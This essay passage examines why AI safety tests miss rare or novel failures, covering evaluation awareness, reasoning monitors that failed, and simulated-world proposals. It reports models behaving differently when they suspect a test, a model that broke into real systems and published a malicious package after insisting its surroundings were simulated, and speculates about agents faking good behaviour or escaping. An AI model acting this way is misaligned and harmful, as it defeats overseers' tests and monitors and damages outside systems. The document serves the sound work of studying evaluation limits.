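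OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. On a service with a billion messages a day, behaviour just below that rate could occur almost 5,000 times daily. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a million simulated conversations have less than a 10% chance of containing one. By the rule of three, the developer would need to simulate 30 million for a 95% chance. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling dangerous conversations and correcting for the bias, which works only if the developer has some idea which conversations are dangerous.

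To check GPT-5.4 after its release, the researchers searched about 700,000 real conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. Recognising a new kind takes more than one example, so they assumed that they would notice any that occurred at least ten times. A behaviour with a rate of one in 35,000 should occur about 20 times in a sample of this size, and has only a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. If there were up to ten new kinds of misbehaviour, the chance of missing at least one that occurs at or above that rate would be at most 5%.

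The calculation is sound, but it assumes that the audit catches every behaviour with ten examples. The main evidence for the audit's sensitivity is a retrospective test showing that it would have discovered calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that is only one behaviour, and a fairly common one. The graders also rely on the reasoning that models write before they answer, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions.

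#### New uses

Old conversations contain only what people asked of the old model. If the delivery company lets its complaints agent reroute robots for the first time, no earlier conversation will include a customer who demands a reroute. This is a representation gap, so sampling more old conversations won't help.

For ordinary chats, old prefixes seem to stay useful for forecasting. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, when people were talking to much weaker models. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. About 64% of the time, they correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing. This is encouraging for outside auditors, who cannot see a company's private records. But Williams and colleagues caution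 that none of their results show the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

The main study also excluded some current uses: business accounts, outside software that calls the model directly, temporary chats, and conversations with attached files. A forecast for ChatGPT's ordinary users may not apply to a company that uses the same model to process its contracts.

#### Longer interactions

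Deployment Simulation generates only the next reply, so the earlier replies in each prefix come from the old model. Suppose the new complaints agent tends to promise refunds too quickly and later invents a company rule to avoid paying them, while the old agent never made such promises. A replay might reveal the hasty promise, but it would miss the invented rule because no prefix contains a promise for the new agent to break.

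OpenAI reports that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve its forecasts in early experiments. That is plausible for chats, where each reply depends mostly on the user's last message, but when an agent works for days, its own earlier actions shape much more of the situation it faces. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) object more broadly to judging alignment by a model's outputs under fixed inputs.

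### Tests that look like tests

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This is a coverage problem. One dimension of every situation is whether it looks like a test, and a set of recognisable tests samples only one side of that dimension. If q is the share of situations that a model takes for tests, its overall failure rate is

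q × (failure rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − q) × (failure rate when it doesn't)

Suppose a model fails in 0.1% of the situations it thinks are tests and in 2% of all others. If it recognises all of a developer's tests, the developer will measure a failure rate of about 0.1%. If it mistakes 5% of real situations for tests, it will fail about 1.9% of the time in deployment. Running more tests that the model recognises would make the developer's estimate more precise, but no closer to the deployment rate.

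Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable different material was to GPT-5.2. Separate copies of the model read each transcript and judged whether it came from a test or from real use. Other monitors checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test, or speculated about how someone would score or supervise it:

| Material | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about scoring or supervision |
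|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 62% |
| Tests for exploiting flawed scoring | 100% | 1.2% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench, a public programming test | 100% | 0% | 29% |

The model mostly recognised ordinary tests by obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions. Real conversations that it mistook for tests often involved homework or users trying out what the model could do.

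Replayed conversations look real because everything except the last reply is real. But these figures are averages over mostly harmless chats. A developer needs realism most in the few situations where a model might do something dangerous, and those may be the hardest to make convincing. When the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran real tasks through its own test environment, models couldn't reliably tell these runs from the originals, but they could still recognise its safety-relevant scenarios to some extent.

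A model's written reasoning also reveals only some of its suspicions that it is being tested. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview during behavioural tests and found that, in about 29% of transcripts, the model suspected a test but did not write about it. According to Kumari, Anthropic accepts in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that this weakens behavioural tests as evidence of alignment.

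### Recognising a test and acting differently

Even a model that recognises every test may not change its behaviour as a result. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of openly available language models, finds that how well a model detects tests, how much detection affects its behaviour, and how far researchers can control either can diverge substantially.

When models behave differently in a test than in deployment, they may behave worse in the test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how well six OpenAI models respected warnings in a test and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models' reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57% to 84%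 of test runs, but in only 5% to 24% of real ones.

Success seems to have depended on the model's guess about the purpose of the test. According to Infobae, models that correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings succeeded 61% of the time, while those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material succeeded 23% of the time. An agent that suspects a planted instruction has a reason to ignore a genuine warning. Those figures alone could reflect some other difference between the runs, so Hsu and Arnesen also changed what they told the models. Telling them they were being evaluated had no significant effect. Telling them the correct purpose raised success substantially, and telling them a wrong one lowered it.

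A small experiment on another company's model seems to point the other way. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of a task designed to tempt it, but in only 7% when a sentence added to the prompt described the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence made hardly any difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). The author calls these results very tentative, and they come from a single task. They may even fit Hsu and Arnesen's explanation, because the added sentence told the model both that the task was part of a benchmark and that the benchmark measured behaviour.

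Developers therefore can't correct a test score by assuming that models always behave better in tests than in real use. The score can be too high or too low, and the error can change from one version of a model to the next. The scores may still help developers compare models. OpenAI reports that models that did better in the test of warnings also tended to do better in real use.

### Would an assessment detect a misaligned model?

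When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, its report on the model rated overall alignment risk as "low". Anthropic later assessed the incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, and concluded that its "pre-release auditing did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it.

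Mythos 5 was told that its surroundings were simulated, and it repeatedly wrote that they were, despite considerable evidence that they weren't. Anthropic then reran the model from various points in the transcript with altered evidence. Making the surroundings look more real led the model to acknowledge possible harm more often but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence that they were real was unambiguous.

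Anthropic has built a cybersecurity exercise that mixes signs of simulation with signs of reality and has no permitted solution, a combination it admits it had never tried before. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. In every case, the newer models first stated that their environment was simulated, and this time they were right. The experiment therefore can't show how they would act on the real internet, and Anthropic says it is unsure how far the results generalise.

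How likely an assessment is to detect a problem like this depends on several factors, which multiply:

expected detections = number of runs × share of runs with the critical situation × chance that the model misbehaves there × chance that the audit recognises it

Suppose one run in 10,000 contains the critical situation, the model misbehaves in 80% of those runs, and the audit detects half of the resulting misbehaviour. Then 100,000 runs should produce about four detections, with a 98% chance of at least one. If the model recognises the situation as a test and misbehaves only 1% of the time, the chance of any detection falls to about 5%. If no run contains the situation, as in Anthropic's earlier tests, the chance is zero.

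Some critical situations take longer to arise than a short assessment lasts. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a 24-hour alignment review that Anthropic carried out before letting Claude Mythos Preview work widely as an agent inside the company. The most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, during monitored internal use. The institute concludes that testing before deployment is necessary but can't be the main means of control.

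Records of real behaviour help only if someone searches the right ones. Anthropic's first search for break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a fourth because it left out a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of an internet connection and had Claude review the 9.2 million the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. But Anthropic found that its new monitors of written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in, because they accepted the model's claim that its surroundings were simulated.

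## Can evolved minds, or minds grown in simulated worlds, tell us how advanced AI will behave?

Developers can't test an AI system that doesn't exist yet, so some people look for evidence in the minds that evolution has produced. Others propose growing artificial minds in simulated worlds and watching what they do. Both kinds of mind differ from the advanced AI we want to understand, so anyone who generalizes from them has to explain why the differences don't matter.

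### The inference from nature

The argument from evolved minds has four steps:

1. Evolution has tried many kinds of mind.
2. The intelligent ones share some trait, such as a strong drive to survive.
3. They share it because intelligence requires it or leads to it.
4. Advanced AI will be intelligent, so it will have the trait too.

People often leave out the third step, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. For example, all intelligent animals are also made of cells, but nobody expects AI to be.

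The first step is weaker than it looks. Evolution has tried an enormous number of individual animals, but most of them inherited the basic plan of their brains from a few ancestors, so they are no more independent than a million robot runs on 1,000 street maps. Suppose that high intelligence arose separately in three lineages, such as mammals, birds and octopuses, and that all three have the trait. If we treat them as random draws from all possible intelligent minds, the largest share p of minds without the trait that we can't reject at the 95% level satisfies

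(1 − p)³ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 63%

Three lineages are therefore too few even to rule out that most intelligent minds lack the trait. They also aren't a random sample, because all three evolved on one planet, from ancestors that already had nerve cells, through a search that produces some variations far more often than others.

Natural selection also filters the sample. Animals that don't try to survive leave few descendants, so even beetles run from danger. We would therefore find a survival drive in nearly every species even if it had nothing to do with intelligence.

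The inference from evolved minds to AI is stronger when distant lineages evolved the same trait separately. Such a trait is probably either useful to many kinds of mind or easy for evolution to reach. Only usefulness gives us much reason to expect it in AI, because developers don't search by mutating DNA. Cannell (2022) claims in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* that evolution found the same general learning architecture several times, in both vertebrates and invertebrates, but gives little evidence. Even if the claim is true, minds that learn in the same way can want different things.

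For some traits, there is a better argument that doesn't involve animals. Staying in operation helps an agent achieve almost any goal, so an AI might resist being switched off whether or not anything like evolution produced it. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence.

### Will competition make AI selfish?

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI systems will undergo natural selection. Boudry and Friederich explain in *The Selfish Machine* that his argument relies on three conditions for natural selection formulated by the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring resemble their parents. AI systems meet all three, since they differ from each other and companies keep and copy the successful ones. Natural selection usually favours selfishness, and altruism evolves only in special circumstances,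 such as among relatives or between individuals who can return favours. Hendrycks therefore expects advanced AI to become selfish and domineering.

Boudry and Friederich reply that a process can meet Lewontin's minimal conditions without closely resembling evolution in the wild. Wild animals evolve by small, random steps and inherit mainly from their parents. AI developers make large, planned changes, borrow ideas from rivals and select systems for the traits they want. This is closer to breeding domestic animals, where even strong selection can favour docility.

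But breeders can select only for traits they notice, and may get other traits along with them. For example, the persistence of OpenAI's long-running model extended to trying to get past the limits of its environment. The comparison with breeding is a good reply to the claim that competition by itself will make AI selfish, but it doesn't show that deliberate selection will make AI safe. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks on one point, that if AI systems "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision, they would compete much as wild organisms do, which could be very dangerous.

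### The space of possible minds

Some people reject all generalisations about minds. Humans share the same basic brain design, so they occupy only a tiny dot on an imaginary map of every possible mind. "Artificial intelligence" covers almost everything outside the dot, so two AI systems could differ from each other far more than any two people do. If a design takes up to a trillion bits to specify, there are about 2 to the power of a trillion designs. Each one is a possible counterexample to a claim that all minds do something, and a possible example for a claim that at least one mind does it.

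This is a good reason not to predict what an AI will do by imagining ourselves in its place. But it concerns all the minds that could exist, and developers will build only a few of them. The no-free-lunch theorem has the same limitation, since it averages over every possible pattern of failures, while real robots fail only in certain ways. Training might be as selective among minds as evolution is among RNA shapes, most of which never occur in nature, so we can't infer from the number of possible minds whether training will produce strange ones.

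Some of this disagreement comes from confusing a learning method with the mind it produces. There may be only a few practical ways to build a general learner, so different developers could arrive at the same one, as mathematicians did when they independently discovered the fast Fourier transform, a method for breaking a signal into waves. But one method can produce minds with many different goals. If developers trained the same brain-like learner with 1,000 different reward functions, they might get 1,000 minds with different desires. Those minds might still behave alike for a while, because knowledge and resources are useful for almost any goal.

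### Why training is not evolution

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) argues that we can learn almost nothing from evolution about how AI will develop. The "sharp left turn" is a scenario in which an AI's abilities suddenly improve in many areas at once, while the methods that kept it aligned stop working. People who expect this often point to humans, whose abilities increased sharply in a tiny fraction of evolutionary time.

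Pope attributes the explosion in human capabilities to a peculiar flaw in evolution. Nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only its genes remain. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, one brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution makes one. Culture let people pass on some of what they learned. Pope calculates that even if only a ten-thousandth of this learning survives each generation, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

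AI training doesn't have this flaw. Developers use most of their computing power to train one large model directly, whereas a process like evolution would start millions of small learners from scratch and delete each one after a single step of selection. So there is no billionfold waste of learning for a sudden change to recover. Pope thinks AI progress might still accelerate sharply if AI systems contribute to AI research or seek out their own training data, but he expects these changes to be less abrupt than the human one and easier to study in advance.

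The figures are very rough, since one update in a brain and one generation of selection are hardly comparable units, but the argument only needs the gap between the figures to be enormous, and it is. The argument is more vulnerable to a change in how people use AI. If millions of agents each learned something during a task and lost it when the task ended, a reliable way to pool what they learned could have an effect a little like that of culture, though Pope's argument suggests the jump would be much smaller.

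Pope's reasoning also counts against reassuring comparisons. If the process that produced a trait in animals has no counterpart in AI training, the trait is not evidence about AI. Humans may have evolved to care about others because they lived among relatives and neighbours who could return favours. Unless training includes a counterpart to those conditions, human kindness is no better evidence of how AI will behave than human ambition is.

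### Which minds does training favour?

Training has its own biases. Louis and colleagues, who found that mutation produces some RNA shapes far more often than others, have argued that neural networks are similarly biased towards simple functions. A single artificial neuron is enough to show how this can happen before any training. Give it two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is 0 or 1, and let it answer yes if

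b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > 0

There are four possible pairs of inputs and two possible answers to each, so there are 2⁴, or 16, possible rules. If they were equally likely, each would have a 6.25% chance. But if we draw b, w₁ and w₂ at random from the same bell curve centred on zero, we get very different chances. Here are five of the rules:

| Rule | Chance |
|---|---|
| Always yes | 27.7% |
| Always no | 27.7% |
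| Yes only if both inputs are 0 | 4.2% |
| Yes only if both inputs are 1 | 1.5% |
| Yes only if the inputs differ | 0% |

More than half of all random neurons ignore their inputs completely. Large networks can represent very complicated functions, but if they are similarly biased toward simple ones, training will tend to find simple functions among the vast number that fit the data. Training would then sample a small region of the space of minds, and many of the strangest designs would be very unlikely.

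The simplest function that fits the data may not be the one the developers want. Suppose that all the wet pavements in the delivery robot's training images are dark. "Slow down on dark ground" then works as well as "slow down on wet ground", and is probably easier to learn. But a robot that follows this rule will slide on wet, pale stone. Similarly, "do what the developers want" and "do what the developers will approve of when they check" may produce the same behavior throughout training, and the first isn't necessarily simpler.

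Cannell expects AI to be familiar rather than alien because it will learn from human language and culture, and notes that language models already show some human-like biases in reasoning. Training on human data does make a very alien mind less likely. But a system can learn human habits of thought from text without learning human goals, and many human goals are dangerous in a powerful agent.

### Raising altruists in a sealed world

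These arguments don't settle what a given design will want, so Cannell proposes to find out by experiment. The agents in the experiment would start out selfish and become altruistic as they grow up:

1. A young agent seeks "empowerment", meaning knowledge, skills and control over its future. Cannell thinks that general intelligence probably can't develop without some drive of this kind.
2. By living among other agents, it learns to predict what they want.
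3. A simple built-in detector finds the part of the agent's network that represents what others want, and links it to the agent's own goals.
4. By the end of its development, the agent acts mainly for the benefit of others.

The third step is difficult because learning could put that representation anywhere among billions of connections. Cannell suggests that brains solve such problems with crude innate circuits. Babies are born with a face detector that recognises little more than a smiley, but it can still pick out the much better face-recognition circuits that develop later. Engineers could also use inspection tools to find the right circuits in one agent, then use those circuits as the detector in the next. Timing also matters, because an agent that becomes altruistic too early may not learn enough, and one that does so too late may already be powerful and selfish.

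Developers would test these designs in a "simbox", a sealed simulated world in which small societies of agents compete and cooperate to survive. They would create situations where agents must give something up to help others. Human judges would score the agents' decisions, and simpler AI programs would learn to predict those scores so that developers could evaluate many more decisions. The developers would then improve the most promising designs and test them with more capable agents. In the hardest test, an agent that has won control of its world would have to choose between keeping that power forever and sacrificing its life to resurrect and empower everyone else. Developers could also let the losers of several such worlds choose which winner's world they would rather live in.

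The agents must not know that they are in a test. They grow up with primitive technology and without concepts such as "computer" or "simulation". Magic stands in for advanced technology, including doomsday weapons. The agents never receive the judges' scores, so they can't learn to please the judges. Cannell also advises against religions in which gods reward kindness after death, because believers might be kind for the reward, which would be a form of evaluation awareness even in agents that had never heard of computers.

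The agents' ignorance is also supposed to keep them contained. Cannell argues that a genius raised in a village around 400 BCE might at best have become a philosopher like Plato, and would have had almost no chance of breaking out of a simulation. Developers could therefore make mistakes safely and learn how altruism changes as agents become more intelligent. Ideally, this would take only about as much compute as one extra training run, because simulating the world takes little compute compared with running the minds in it.

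Current language models are poor candidates for this test. Their training text covers computers, simulations and AI safety, and Claude Mythos 5 even mistook real systems for simulated ones. To get agents ignorant of these subjects, developers would have to train new ones without most of the text that makes current models so capable.

### Would the altruism survive outside?

When an agent passes the test, developers use its design to train a new agent on real-world knowledge, and they release the new agent instead. Critics of the proposal, who often strongly favour simulated tests as an extra precaution, worry that the same training procedure could produce a kind agent in a world of magic and a dangerous one in a world of computers.

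More runs wouldn't resolve this worry, because they provide no evidence about situations that the simulator can never produce. Such situations might be a small share of the delivery robot's real use, but they are all of the altruistic agents' real use, because the agents would know about computers in every real situation and in no simulated one. The upper limit on the agents' failure rate is therefore 100%, however many worlds the developers run. To learn anything about the real world, the developers need a reason to believe that altruism doesn't depend on this knowledge.

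Cannell's reason is that "intelligence transcends physics". An agent that has learned to recognise and help other minds should be able to do so in many different worlds, so a simulation only has to be rich enough to develop and test that ability. Human history offers some support, since children born 2,000 years ago grew up with very different beliefs from children born today but seem to have been just as capable of love and sympathy. A good alignment method should likewise work across such large differences in belief.

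This comparison is less reassuring when we look at who received the sympathy. Slavery was widely accepted in the ancient world, so people with much the same brains as ours had very different views about whose welfare mattered. Hardly any of them also had the kind of power that an advanced AI might have.

The critics think a simbox is most useful for checking a theory. Developers who understand how a design might fail can build worlds that provoke that failure. If they just adjust the design until the agents behave well, they have much less reason to expect the same behaviour elsewhere. Defenders reply that deep learning has advanced mostly through trial and error. That is true, but researchers could fix an image classifier that failed on new photographs and try again, whereas a powerful agent that turns out to be selfish after its release may not allow a second attempt.

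Developers could narrow the gap by teaching the simulated agents about computers. This would test whether the agents' goals change when they learn what kind of world they might be living in. That change most needs testing, but it is also one of the riskiest to test, because agents that know about computers could realize they are in a simulation and then fake good behavior or try to escape.

The altruism may also be the wrong kind. Cannell suggests that agents could aim to increase other people's empowerment, since this helps with almost any long-term goal and is easier than working out exactly what each person values. But people want options partly so that they can use them up. An agent that cared only about our options might resurrect everyone, which would earn it full marks on a test that ended there, and then stop us from using up the options it had given us.

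### Evolution in a grid world

Much simpler artificial societies already exist. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) describes worlds of up to about a million squares and more than 60,000 agents. Each agent has its own small neural network with 10,000 to 25,000 parameters and no memory. The agents get no rewards and learn nothing during their lives. They need water, energy and a substance called biomass to survive, and an agent that has gathered enough can copy itself with small random changes to its network. When an agent dies, whatever it was carrying stays on the square where it died.

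The researchers varied the agents' senses and the size of the world. In one set of experiments, the world was a beach beside an ocean. Agents without a compass could sense only their own condition and what was on their square. In a typical run, some wandered onto land, couldn't find their way back to the water and died. Each death moved biomass from the sea to the beach. Eventually the sea could no longer feed the population, and the last agent died after about 185,000 steps.

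Agents with a compass started much the same way. But after about 150,000 steps, some began to walk inland, eat the biomass left by the dead and return to the water. Within another 50,000 steps they had cleared the beach, and the population then stayed largely stable until the run ended at two million steps. Bejjani and colleagues call this behaviour mining, and consider it to have emerged once the biomass on land falls at least 10% below its peak.

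The size of the world also affected whether mining emerged. The smallest world had 64 × 64 squares and 128 agents at the start, and the largest had 1,024 × 1,024 squares and 32,768 agents. When agents had a compass, mining emerged in all four runs at every size from 256 × 256 upwards, but less consistently in smaller worlds. Populations in smaller worlds were also more likely to die out. The paper contradicts itself about whether mining appeared sooner in small or large worlds, so its results on speed are unclear.

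Results also varied with the shape of the land. In worlds of 512 × 512 squares, agents with a compass learned to mine in all four runs on an island and all four on an isthmus, but in only three of four beside a channel and two of four around a lake. The researchers suspect that the island and isthmus were easier because walking straight east or west there always leads back to water, while the other two maps have no such simple rule. Four runs per condition are too few to measure these differences precisely.

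In other experiments, the world was all ocean and the agents could attack each other. Agents that could see nearby squares moved less, ate more and had larger populations than those that couldn't. They also attacked fairly rarely, but about 75% of their attacks killed. It is less clear that vision caused the high kill rate, because blind agents in large worlds sometimes had one too, apparently when they crowded together.

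These agents change only by mutation, so by Pope's standard they are poor evidence about the goals of trained AI. Aaron Walsman, who led the study, says the aim is to find out what conditions certain behaviours need in order to emerge (John 2026, *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?*, Kempner Institute, Harvard). Knowing those conditions also helps anyone testing AI in a simulated society to explain why a behaviour might be missing.

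Sometimes the behaviour is just rare. Suppose it emerges on average once in ten billion actions. If 128 agents each act for two million steps, they take 256 million actions and have about a 2.5% chance of producing it. Over the same number of steps, 32,768 agents take 65.5 billion actions and have a 99.9% chance. Running 256 separate worlds of 128 agents would then work as well as running one world of 32,768.

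But more small worlds don't help if the behaviour needs something none of them has. A world 64 squares wide, for example, has no room for a 200-square journey inland. Walsman explains that a small population is also more likely to die out early from a harmful development, before useful behaviours can become established. Bejjani and colleagues ran further experiments to check that their large worlds weren't simply averaging out the results of many small ones.

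The rules of a simulated world can exclude a behaviour however large the world is. The agents on the beach had no way to attack, so those runs could never have produced predators, however long they lasted. Similarly, if agents in a sealed society can't copy themselves, hide messages or gain control of the others' food, we can't learn from it how agents would behave outside, where they can do these things. Size and rules may also interact in ways that nobody can predict yet. According to John, Walsman doesn't know whether something like a virtual octopus would need an enormous world or could emerge in a small, well-designed one.
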